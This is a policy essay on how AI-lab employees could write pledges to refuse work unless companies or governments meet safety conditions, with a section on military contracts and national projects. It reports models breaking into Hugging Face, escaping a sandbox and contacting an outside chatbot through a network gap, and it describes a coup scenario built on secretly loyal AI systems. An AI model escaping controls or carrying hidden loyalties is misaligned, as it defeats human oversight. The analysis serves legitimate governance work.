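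*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement, was much easier for staff to sign. It asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz credits its success to three choices of wording: it asked for preparation rather than a slowdown now, used "pace" instead of "pause", and didn't spell out how bad the dangers might be.

People who disagree deeply signed the same text. One OpenAI employee wrote that they were "not in favor of stopping" and hoped for many superintelligences living alongside people. Leo Gao, also at OpenAI, described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signers, said they don't want a pause (Beatrice Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

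Even so, the signers were a small part of the workforce. On the day of publication, they made up 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, according to a count that Mowshowitz reprints. The staff numbers came from LinkedIn and included salespeople and lawyers, so the share among researchers was probably higher. A copy of the list from the same day, which akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Nearly a quarter withheld their names from a statement that two of the main employers endorsed, though some may have feared strangers online more than their managers.

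The three letters differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of wording. The July statement came out a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which must have helped attract signatures. Management also helped. Sam Altman said OpenAI had contributed to the language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing any of the letters was a smaller sacrifice than refusing work, so a pledge to stop would very likely attract fewer than 9.8% of Anthropic's staff.

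Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that phrases such as "address emerging risks" let signers and readers understand different things. Mowshowitz agrees that the ambiguity was deliberate and thinks it was right. Both have a point. An open letter can be ambiguous because nobody has to decide whether anyone has breached it, but an ambiguous condition in a pledge to refuse work would cause an argument when signers had to decide whether the company had met it. Ambiguity about the reasons does no harm, so the July drafters' method still works if the pledge leaves out why the condition matters and states exactly what the company must do.

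### Eight candidates

The ratings below are judgements, and better wording could improve several of them.

| Condition | Broad support | Cheap | Staff can see a breach | Comes before harm | Hard to evade | Goes beyond the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No, the company writes it | Barely |
| Give notice before weakening it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fairly | Yes |
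| Write a safety case before internal use of a new model | Mostly | Days to weeks | Partly | Yes | Partly | Mostly |
| Allow outside testing before release | Mostly | Yes, if short | Yes, if testers publish | Yes | Only with detailed wording | Partly |
| Disclose serious incidents publicly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Only for the next one | Partly | Yes |
| No retaliation for raising concerns | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes | No | Partly |
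| Let individuals decline a task | Mostly | Yes, if few use it | Yes | Yes | Fairly | Yes |
| Pause after a confirmed loss of control | Mostly | A week or two | Yes | Only for the next one | Depends on who confirms it | Yes |

The last column depends mainly on California and the European Union. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must publish any important change to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days. They must also report the most serious incidents to a state office within 15 days and send that office summaries of the risks from models in internal use. They may not punish certain staff who report dangers.

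Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a code of practice. Under the code, they give their frameworks and risk reports to the AI Office, arrange independent testing, with some exceptions, and report serious incidents. Much of this information goes to officials but not to the public or the companies' own staff.

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic would take in about every eight minutes at the revenue it had reached by July. A condition that repeats the law could still be useful if the state didn't enforce it, but it would be a poor first condition to set.

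### Holding a company to its own framework

The demand that a company publish a safety framework is mostly out of date. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had one by December 2025, including all seven frontier companies named earlier except Alibaba and DeepSeek.

If a pledge requires a company to follow its safety framework, it has to name the document, because the company may have two. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties, while its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework sets out its own approach, including practices that go further than the law. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is also voluntary, and the company covers California's requirements in separate documents. The promises that go beyond the law are probably the easiest to drop, because they are voluntary.

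In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The new policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the second list on its own. It argues that if a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace. It still promises to delay development when it has a clear lead or when all its closest competitors have strong protections of their own.

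That argument is serious, but staff who agree with it could still object to how easily Anthropic dropped the promise. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic issued four more versions by 8 July. It promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning.

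The July version also changes who could spot a breach. Anthropic previously shared unredacted risk reports with all staff who had ordinary clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees, and the rest see a version with a few redactions. Anthropic says this is because the company is growing and some of the information is very sensitive. Both are true, but a pledge that depends on those reports now needs some members who receive the unredacted version.

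OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) describes an internal advisory group that reviews the evidence on a model and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. The revision also lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

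A demand for thirty days' public notice before any such change passes all six tests fairly well. It burdens the company only if the company is in a hurry to lower a standard. Anyone can check compliance by comparing the date of the notice with the date of the change. Staff would also learn of the change while they could still act on it, unlike Google's staff when the company dropped its weapons promise in 2025.

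If a pledge requires notice only when a company weakens a safety commitment, the company and the researchers may disagree about which changes count. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that one of its security standards had to stop, leaving out sophisticated insiders. It called this a "minor revision" in its change log. Eight days later, it announced that it was applying the standard for the first time. Anthropic may have had good technical reasons for the change, but nobody outside the company could know whether it would have met the old wording. A pledge can avoid this dispute by requiring notice of every change except those that only add duties.

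### New models inside the company

Staff use a new model for weeks or months before its release, which most people think of as the dangerous moment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, treats the move to internal use as a big change in risk. According to the fullest account, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, a model that leaves the isolated research systems can reach the internet, staff messages and OpenAI's source code.

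OpenAI now requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before staff can use it in this way, and another before release. These reviews fall short of a safety case, which is a written argument that somebody else can check. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, OpenAI says that structured safety documents "should be required" before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, and calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, but by then staff using the model, or the model itself, may have been at work for a month.

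A reasonable condition would be that the company finishes the safety case before internal use begins and lets all research staff read it. Ensuring that the safety case is good would be harder. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI withdrew from its own staff because it misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. A safety case based on those tests would have been wrong. OpenAI found the problem by monitoring the model in use, so the condition should also require monitoring.

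### Incidents and pauses

In September, OpenAI set itself deadlines for disclosing incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that cases ready for disclosure become public within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Larger investigations, which generally involve other organisations, take longer. Any employee can flag a case and take it to senior leaders if their managers overrule them. Under the November rules, OpenAI's safety advisory group settles disagreements about whether to publish.

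This is more than the law requires and could serve as a model for other companies. But the worst cases will tend to go on the slowest disclosure track, because a break-in at another company, like the one at Hugging Face, involves an outside organisation. The earliest of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September had happened the previous October. A better condition would require a two-paragraph public notice within fifteen working days of any incident in which a model gets around a control, with the details to follow once they are safe to publish.

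California's rule doesn't fill this gap, because companies report to the state in confidence and the rule covers only a narrow set of events, such as a loss of control that injures someone. It's debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in would qualify.

OpenAI paused work twice in 2026 after a loss of control, without having pledged to, so a condition requiring such pauses may be less demanding than it sounds. In August it said it had stopped some training of its next models for two weeks. This followed what *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes as a model escaping its sandbox, an isolated test system. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes after that. Staff stopped the job two and a half hours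 later, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it fixed the fault.

Eleven days is within the group's budget, but close to its limit. Anthropic says it is free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and argues that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that led to OpenAI's pause. If the safeguards do prevent it, a promise to pause after such an event would require very little of Anthropic.

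If a pledge depends on a "confirmed" trigger and only the company can confirm it, the company can avoid the trigger by saying nothing. Several outside experts told Fortune that the Hugging Face break-in may have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's framework, at which the company had promised to halt development until it had better controls. A week after the disclosure, OpenAI had not confirmed whether the break-in reached that level. A pledge could instead name a concrete event, such as a model reaching a computer outside the company without permission.

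Requiring a company to pause work whenever it finds a problem gives it a reason not to look. OpenAI noticed the September incident quickly because it monitors everything its frontier models do in training. To avoid discouraging such monitoring, the pause should apply only to the affected training and end as soon as the company has published the cause and the fix.

### Protection for staff

Anthropic's policy lets staff report breaches anonymously and choose who receives the report. The company promises that it will protect them from retaliation and that no contract will stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Much of what the 13 signers of Right to Warn wanted in 2024 is now in this policy or in California law, although nobody can say how much their letter contributed.

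A ban on retaliation is a poor trigger for refusing to work, because colleagues can rarely tell whether someone was given a dull project as punishment. Gag clauses are much easier to check for, since employees can read their own contracts. A group could therefore make the removal of gag clauses a condition, and ask for protection from retaliation as part of any settlement.

The right to decline a task, which the DeepMind organisers want mainly because of military work, makes no model safer by itself. It may still be worth asking for early, because members who already had it could carry out many later refusals without breaking their contracts. Anthropic's policy protects people who report a breach but doesn't let them refuse to work on the model concerned. The right does a company very little harm unless many people use it at once, so management will want limits.

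A group that hasn't yet won any concessions could reasonably start by asking for notice of changes to a company's safety framework and a short outside test. The request for a test needs much more careful wording than the request for notice.

### Drafting the outside test

In 2026 Altman said that OpenAI would give outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate safety. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive than that. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four organisations are taking part: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They work on site in a secure environment, with rules about when they can publish. Some restrictions are sensible, since a stolen model could do great damage. But anyone who had made their work conditional on "employee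 level" access would now have to argue about what that phrase means.

Suppose staff at an imaginary company had signed this:

> We will stop capability research if the company releases a new model without giving independent experts employee-level access to test its safety.

The company wants to launch quickly, so it gives the model to all its staff and forty business customers, and calls this a preview rather than a release. It describes the model as an update to the previous one rather than a new one. The independent experts it picks are a consultancy that gets most of its income from the company. The consultants get the same access as a sales employee. They have two days with an early version, which the company then trains for another month, and their contract forbids them to publish anything. When a few signatories object, their colleagues can't agree on whether cleaning data for the next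 model is capability research.

Nobody in this story has to lie, and several of the steps are ordinary business practice. A tighter version might read:

> A tester listed in the annex must have ten working days with a model before the company lets any customer or more than 200 employees use it outside isolated research systems, or lets it change the company's own code. Before then, the tester must also run the model with safeguards off, read its full reasoning, see the results of the company's own safety tests, and publish whether it got this access and whether it found a serious danger that the company has not fixed. The company may withhold technical details but not these two answers. The model needs another test once later updates have used, in total, 5% of the computing power that went into the tested version. If the company opens the model to these users or lets it change the company's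 code before the answers are public, signatories will stop all work on that model and its successor until the answers are published.

The longer text doesn't use the words "release", "new", "independent" or "employee-level". The part about code covers a company that gives a model to thirty people, each running hundreds of AI agents. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem, so counting human users is no longer enough. The 5% rule adds updates together because otherwise a company could make twenty small updates and never repeat the test.

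The tester's ten working days can overlap with the company's launch preparations, so the actual delay might be only two or three days. Staff can spot a breach without special access by checking whether the two answers are on the tester's website when the model comes out. Somebody still has to rule on odd cases, but there should be fewer of them.

The tester has no veto, so the company could publish a finding of serious danger and launch the model the next day without breaching the condition. A veto would strengthen the condition but would also deter signatories who don't trust outsiders to decide when their product ships. The list of testers is another weak point, since an organisation that relies on the company for access may be reluctant to embarrass it. Members should choose the testers themselves and keep at least three on the list.

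### Does a condition that everyone accepts change anything?

A sceptic would say that if a condition is easy for a company to meet and nearly all its staff agree with it, the company either meets it already or soon will, so the pledge only adds paperwork.

Companies have dropped promises that were easy to make once they became hard to keep. Anthropic's commitment to pause required no sacrifice in 2023, when no model was near the level that would require a pause. Keeping it became harder as models improved and rivals caught up, and the company then removed it. Google likewise dropped its promise on weapons. A pledge that researchers sign while a condition is easy to meet will still be in place when meeting it becomes hard. By then, the pledge may be the only thing that makes it hard for the company to drop its promise.

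Conditions can also spread between companies. Under its current policy, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's protections if they are a clear improvement and it could adopt them at similar cost. If OpenAI's staff won a proper outside test, Anthropic could therefore come under pressure to match it, even if nobody at Anthropic refused to do any work. OpenAI's clause about rivals could instead weaken protections, because one careless release elsewhere gives OpenAI grounds to relax its own requirements. Keeping the least careful company from lowering its standards therefore also removes an excuse for the others to lower theirs.

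The group would waste its effort by demanding something that a company already does and has no reason to stop doing, such as asking OpenAI to publish a safety framework. A useful list of conditions should include at least one thing the company doesn't do yet, and at least one that it does but might drop under pressure.

The objection has more force for people who think the danger is extreme. Soares called *Pacing the Frontier* "decent by the standards of 2024" and would presumably rate a ten-day test lower. A company could meet every condition in the table and still build something it can't control. Someone who thinks this is likely can sign a low-bar pledge without giving up a stronger position, as long as the text makes clear that she isn't promising to keep working whenever the conditions are met. The group can promise management not to add to its joint demands for a year, but it shouldn't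 extend that promise to what each member does on her own.

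## Conditions to set for government projects

Anyone can check whether an outside tester published its answers before a company launched a model. But if the customer is a defence ministry, there may be no public launch, and the answers may be secret.

Secrecy makes it harder for a company's researchers and engineers to act together on government projects. Most of the researchers who train a model have no security clearance and don't know how the military uses it. The engineers who install it on a classified network know more, but could go to prison for telling a colleague. Even their employer may know little about how the model is used, because classified networks are often cut off from its own systems.

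A government can also respond to a refusal in ways that an ordinary customer can't. It can blacklist the company, or threaten to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the American president direct private industry for national defence. Or, like any customer, it can buy from a competitor.

The conditions to set depend largely on who runs the work. Under a military contract, a company sells access to a model it built mainly for other customers. It keeps its own safety framework, and researchers who dislike the contract can change teams or employers. In a centralised national project, the government itself would direct development of the most advanced AI, perhaps by putting the leading companies' researchers and chips under one authority. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that a congressional commission has called for a "Manhattan Project" of this kind.

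Researchers would probably have more bargaining power in a national project than under a contract. The Pentagon can switch suppliers quickly, but a project that had absorbed most of the country's leading researchers would have few others to hire. But anyone who left the project might find no similar work in the country.

### The Pentagon dispute of 2026

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's military contracts had never covered the use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no person involved. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted an AI strategy in which it told officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts. The strategy also treated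 testing and evaluation as a "blocker" that a new Barrier Removal Board could waive, according to the legal commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”*.

The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to drop its two limits, according to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*. The Pentagon threatened to stop using Claude, to invoke the Defense Production Act, and to label the company a "supply chain risk", which would keep Claude out of military contracts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the day before the deadline. His *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, since invoking the Act treats Claude as essential and the label treats it as a danger.

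He opposed mass surveillance because he thought it incompatible with democracy, even where it is legal. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he thought current models were too unreliable. He said such weapons might be critical to national defence, and offered to help make them safer. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had run Project Maven, also thought no current language model belonged in a fully autonomous weapon, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026).

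That week, staff at Google and OpenAI published their joint letter asking executives at both companies to "stand together" and refuse the same two uses. The signers didn't promise to do anything if their executives accepted the Pentagon's terms. On the day of the deadline, groups representing workers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft also urged their employers to refuse (Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands*, 2026).

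Hegseth announced the designation that day, and OpenAI signed its own deal within hours. Hegseth had implied that military contractors could no longer do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, read it as covering only the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon.

By then Google was negotiating too. The more than 580 employees who wrote to Pichai on 27 April argued that Google couldn't see how the military used a model on an air-gapped network, so it couldn't enforce any limits it negotiated and should refuse all classified work. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports that a third of them withheld their names for fear of retaliation. Google signed within days. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put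 Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements for classified networks.

The terms differ, though outsiders have seen only parts of them. The entries for Google and OpenAI below rely on Nolan's interviews with legal experts and on a clause from OpenAI's contract that appears in *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*.

| Company | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Safety filters |
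|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (its position) | No mass surveillance | No fully autonomous use | Keep them for both uses |
| OpenAI (signed) | Seems to rule out some kinds | Limits tied to existing law and regulation | No known duty to remove them |
| Google (signed) | "Should not be used for" it, but nothing enforceable | The same, unless people keep appropriate control | Must adjust them if the government asks |

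Even the stronger wording may be hard to enforce. According to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, the Pentagon seems to have used a type of agreement that falls outside its normal contracting rules. If so, the only safeguards and dispute procedures are those the parties wrote into the agreement.

Anthropic is still fighting the designation in court. In August a judge in California called one version of it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another version, based on a different law. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On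 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would do so, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

So far, it looks as if a frontier company can afford the punishment for refusing, at least while its investors agree with the refusal. The contract Anthropic lost was worth about 0.3% of its annualised revenue in July, though it also lost whatever other military contractors would have spent on Claude for Pentagon work. But the military still had a model to use after Anthropic refused.

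Resignations haven't changed Google's terms. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026) reports that Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who left DeepMind in October, told the BBC that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon used its AI and to have no power to veto those uses.

### What to ask of a company with a military contract

The April letter's demand was simple, but it would have been hard for both staff and the company to meet because it ruled out translation and logistics as well as killing.

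Turner's proposal to Google's leaders, later published as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, was narrower. A person would have to make a real judgement about each attack, and nobody could use Google's AI to profile people from bulk data unless those people were already specific suspects or known parties to a conflict. Uses close to either limit would run only on systems that Google could monitor and switch off. If a government insisted on "all lawful use", Google would ask to see the legal memoranda explaining why the intended uses were lawful. A neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would check compliance.

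A review body of seven senior staff would assess sensitive contracts within ten working days, or twenty at most. It couldn't block anything, but each year it would tell all of Google's AI staff how many times the chief executive had overruled it. Nobody could change its mandate without 30 days' notice. Turner also included some clauses he expected to bargain away.

The yearly count is probably the most useful part for a pledge, because staff without clearances could see it. A group could also demand that management tell staff about a military contract before signing it. Google could do both without the Pentagon's permission, which matters when the Pentagon punishes companies for asking. The legal memoranda would be harder to get, since only the government can hand them over and it would probably classify many of them.

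If Google's contract means the company must adjust its safety filters when the government asks, some engineer has to do that work, and staff could also decline it. Signatories could promise not to weaken a safeguard for any government until the review body had seen the reasons. This would resemble what the nine Google engineers did in 2018 when they refused to build the air gap. The promise would be weaker if the job needed only two or three people, because managers could then find someone willing or give the job to an AI agent.

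### Why a government might need people who can refuse

Forethought, a research organisation, begins its argument about coups by pointing out that even dictators depend on other people. A general who wants to seize power has to persuade soldiers to follow, and a president who wants to ignore the courts needs officials to carry out the orders. Some of those soldiers and officials will refuse or warn somebody, and a leader who expects this may never try.

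AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove the need to persuade them. If it obeyed one person, that person could seize power almost alone. AI wouldn't have to replace the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other units didn't intervene.

Researchers provide a similar check at an earlier stage. Today, a project leader who wanted to give a military AI system a hidden loyalty would need skilled engineers, and any of them might refuse or report the plan. Once AI systems do the research, the leader could order them to build the loyalty into the next model. That model would help design its successors and pass the loyalty on, until one of them controlled military equipment.

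In one of Forethought's scenarios, the American government brings all frontier AI development into a national project in 2030 under one director, who gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He then has them make every later system secretly loyal to him, including the army's drones and tanks. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director's robots surround the White House. The elected president would have been safer if the project had kept some human engineers who were willing to refuse the director's orders.

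The scenario, which Forethought published in April 2025, is an illustration and requires AI far more capable than the systems of that time. People are also an unreliable check on coups, since more than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010 and all of them needed human participants. But the argument gives a government a selfish reason to accept some conditions. It also gives researchers a reason to ask for protections that would still work after most of them have gone, such as training AI systems to refuse illegal orders.

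### Six conditions for a national project

The six conditions below are modest enough for most researchers to accept, and none requires the project to stop. As with companies, signatories need to be able to tell when a condition has been broken, which is the hardest requirement to meet in a secret project.

| Condition | What signatories could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Named legal authority and limits on use | The published text | Officials can reinterpret it in secret |
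| Control by more than one person or office | The approval steps in the project's own software | Both may answer to the same superior |
| Safety testing by cleared outsiders | A notice that the test took place | The government can withdraw their clearances |
| Standards no weaker than the companies' own | The rules, against a dated copy | Results may stay secret |
| A protected route to an inspector general or the legislature | The written procedure | Quiet retaliation |
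| Freedom to leave | Their own contracts | Does nothing to the project if few go |

**Legal authority.** The government should name the law that authorises the project and publish a list of prohibited uses of the results. A promise to act lawfully isn't enough, as the example of purchased location records shows. Forethought suggests that the list should include serving the interests of a political party. Staff with security clearances should also be able to read the legal opinions that interpret the list.

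Control by more than one office is probably the most valuable of the six conditions, and it is easy to implement. No single person should be able to change a model's training, remove its safeguards or use it without leaving a record. Engineers could build much of this into the software that controls access to the model, so they would know if somebody removed it. The second approval has to come from officials whom the first office can't dismiss. Requiring signatures from both a director and a deputy adds little if the president can dismiss both at will. Forethought also wants auditors and the legislature to have access to the strongest capabilities for strategy and planning, so that no small group has them to itself.

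Outside testing needs people who hold clearances but don't work for the project. Toda Peace Institute's *When the guardrails come off* proposes independent, security-cleared technical bodies with the power to verify that safeguards work in classified systems. They would be unlikely to find a hidden loyalty without seeing the training data and code. They could report to a legislative committee and publish only the fact that they had finished, whereas a company's tester would give its answers publicly. The law should let the government remove a tester's clearance only for a stated reason that a court can review.

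A pledge should require a national project to do at least as much as the strictest company safety framework requires, and should attach a dated copy of that framework because companies rewrite them. Without this condition, the project could end up with weaker safety rules than the companies it replaced. California's law probably wouldn't bind a federal project, and the Pentagon's January strategy shows how officials in a hurry may treat testing.

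Staff with security clearances need someone to whom they can lawfully report concerns. The usual choice is an inspector general, the internal watchdog of an American government department, but President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them at once in January 2025. Staff should therefore be able to go directly to legislators from both main parties. Retaliation will be as hard to prove as it is at a company, and a government can end someone's job without formally dismissing them by withdrawing their clearance.

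Researchers should make the freedom to leave one of their conditions. Federal employees cannot legally strike, so if researchers became government staff, resigning together could be their only way left to refuse work as a group. The project could discourage resignations with long notice periods, loss of pay or a ban on later work in AI. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb project in 1944, after learning that Germany wasn't building a bomb, and had to agree not to tell his colleagues why. Researchers who leave should keep real secrets, but the terms should let them say that they left because the project broke the conditions.

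A signatory who knows of a breach may still be unable to tell the others about it. The group can work around this by having the inspector general or a legislative committee publish one sentence every three months confirming that the conditions still hold. If the sentence didn't appear, signatories would refuse the work they had promised to refuse, and nobody would have to reveal a secret. An official could publish a false confirmation, but would risk their career.

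Researchers should ask for these conditions before they join. A project that drew staff from a few companies would need hundreds of them to apply for security clearances, and many of the best are foreign citizens who might not get one. Researchers are also not yet bound by secrecy at that stage, whereas once they are inside, even finding out who else has signed could be a security offence.

### The democratic objection

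If the forty engineers who know how to run the largest training project can stop work until the government accepts their terms, a small, rich and unrepresentative group has acquired a power that nobody gave it. Voters can't remove these engineers the way they can remove a president. The Pentagon made much the same complaint about Anthropic, arguing that companies shouldn't dictate how the military uses AI in wartime or in preparing for war.

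The objection is stronger when a democracy has dangerous rivals. Researchers in an authoritarian country could hardly organise a public refusal, so the method slows only the countries that tolerate it. Many potential members share this worry. Amodei wrote that democracies need AI to defeat "autocratic adversaries" and that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions.

Part of the answer is that declining to build something doesn't overrule a government, because officials can still hire other people, as they did when academics boycotted the Strategic Defense Initiative. But this reply gets weaker as the group gets stronger. If nobody else can do the work, a refusal is a veto in practice, and the purpose of an informal union is to make its members hard to replace.

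Whether the group is overriding elected officials depends on what it demands. An engineer who won't work without a named legal authority or a route to the legislature is asking elected officials to decide, but one who refuses because she dislikes a lawful foreign policy is replacing their decision with her own. She may be right to resign, but she has little claim to halt the project. A signatory can test a condition by asking whether she would accept it if engineers who support the opposing party imposed it on a government she had voted for. Control by two offices easily passes this test, while a ban on all military work fails it.

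Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic’s red lines are no substitute for public law* warns that the company's limits are only its leaders' preferences, which a new chief executive or impatient shareholders could drop. A pledge could be dropped in the same way. The worker groups that backed Anthropic in February asked Congress a month later to stop agencies buying personal data without a warrant, and to ban AI for mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Turner's framework lets the company retire its limits once Congress passes substantial legislation on the same uses. A pledge could include a similar clause, though members would have to accept that the legislature might settle the question in a way they hate.

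The conditions themselves would give rivals little time to catch up. If a country led by three months, a three-day delay for testing would use up about 3% of its lead, and Forethought thinks that centralisation could produce a lead of years. A weapon that fails in battle or obeys the wrong person would do far more harm than the delay. But a stoppage to enforce the conditions could last much longer than three days, and the government may not give way. In a war, with a rival close behind, many signatories would reasonably keep working. To be believed, a group should therefore promise something smaller for those circumstances, such as refusing to remove a safeguard or bypass the second approval, while continuing the rest of the work.

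## Writing a pledge that people can safely sign

Many researchers would refuse work if a hundred colleagues did too, but not if only three did. A pledge has to reach a hundred signatures without exposing the people who sign first, and the signers then have to act on it.

### Why willing people don't act

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. Each will join once a certain number of others have. One person needs nobody else, the next needs one other, the next needs two, and so on up to someone who needs 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, then the third, until all 100 are rioting. If the second person needs two others instead of one, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins, because everyone else needs at least two people to be rioting already.

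Two almost identical crowds can behave very differently, so an organiser who sees one researcher refuse and nobody follow can't conclude that the others don't care. Granovetter thought strikes worked similarly, and expected teachers without tenure to need more colleagues on strike before they joined than teachers with tenure would. Researchers on visas probably also need more colleagues to act before they do.

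Real people are less exact than this. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated crowds in which people occasionally joined too early or failed to join on time. They found that these errors made one missing person matter much less. People in their model could also drop out again freely, but a researcher who refuses too early may lose her job, so an organiser shouldn't count on someone going second by accident.

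An assurance contract binds each person only if enough others also sign. Suppose everyone in the changed crowd signs a promise to act once as many others have signed as they require. When all 100 have signed, each person has 99 other signers, which is enough for even the most cautious, so all 100 act without anyone having to go second.

The pledge only works if people sign, though, and in this crowd the most cautious person needs all 99 others. If the person who needs 50 others won't sign, the most cautious person is one short and drops out. That leaves the next most cautious person one short, and so on until 50 people are left. An organiser should therefore collect more signatures than the cautious members say they need.

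Cashman (2026) gives an example closer to office life in *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts*. One employee has already signed a public letter against a company policy. Four others would sign if the letter had enough names, counting their own. One needs two names, one needs three, and the last two need five each. Public recruitment stops at three names, because either of the last two would be only the fourth. If somebody collects both of their signatures in private and publishes them together, the letter has five names, which is enough for everyone. Only the last two needed secrecy, so organisers can recruit bold colleagues openly and save the sealed list for cautious ones.

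The gain from sealing a letter may be modest. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) gives a numerical example that rates how favourable conditions are on a scale from 0 to 1. People sign an open letter once conditions reach 0.643, and a sealed one once they reach 0.618. A sealed letter also needs a few people who will sign regardless of what others do, and it doesn't help if the employer would punish a hundred people as readily as one.

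A pledge to stop work has a further problem. When a sealed letter opens, the signatories have already done what they promised, because they promised only to sign a statement. As Cashman notes, people who promise to join a later strike still have to do it. Sealing the signatures can help gather a hundred signatories, but it can't ensure that they stop work.

### What a signature costs

In an example with invented figures, a researcher would lose $2 million of unvested equity if she were dismissed. If she alone refuses work and has a 50% risk of dismissal, her expected loss is $1 million. If she instead signs a pledge that has a 10% chance of being triggered, and anyone who then acts on it has a 5% risk of dismissal, her expected loss is 10% of 5% of $2 million, or $10,000.

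This comparison makes the pledge look better than it is. Acting together cuts the risk of dismissal from 50% to 5%, which makes her expected loss ten times smaller. The other factor of ten is there only because she will probably never have to act. If the trigger occurs, her expected loss rises to $100,000, and she will have that figure in mind when she decides whether to keep her promise.

The result also depends on several guesses.

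| Assumption | Expected loss from signing |
|---|---|
| As above | $10,000 |
| The trigger has a 50% chance of occurring | $50,000 |
| Few members act, so the risk of dismissal is 25% | $50,000 |
| Both of these | $250,000 |
| As above, plus a 2% chance of an early leak that carries a 30% risk of dismissal | $22,000 |

The 5% risk of dismissal matters most because it assumes that colleagues follow through on the pledge. The chance of the trigger also depends partly on the signatories, since a company that believes they will act has a reason to avoid triggering the pledge. Even a small chance of a leak more than doubles the expected cost of signing, so the choice of who holds the names deserves as much thought as the wording.

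An average also leaves out what the loss would mean to a particular person. Someone who would have to leave the country if dismissed may reasonably refuse even a 5% risk.

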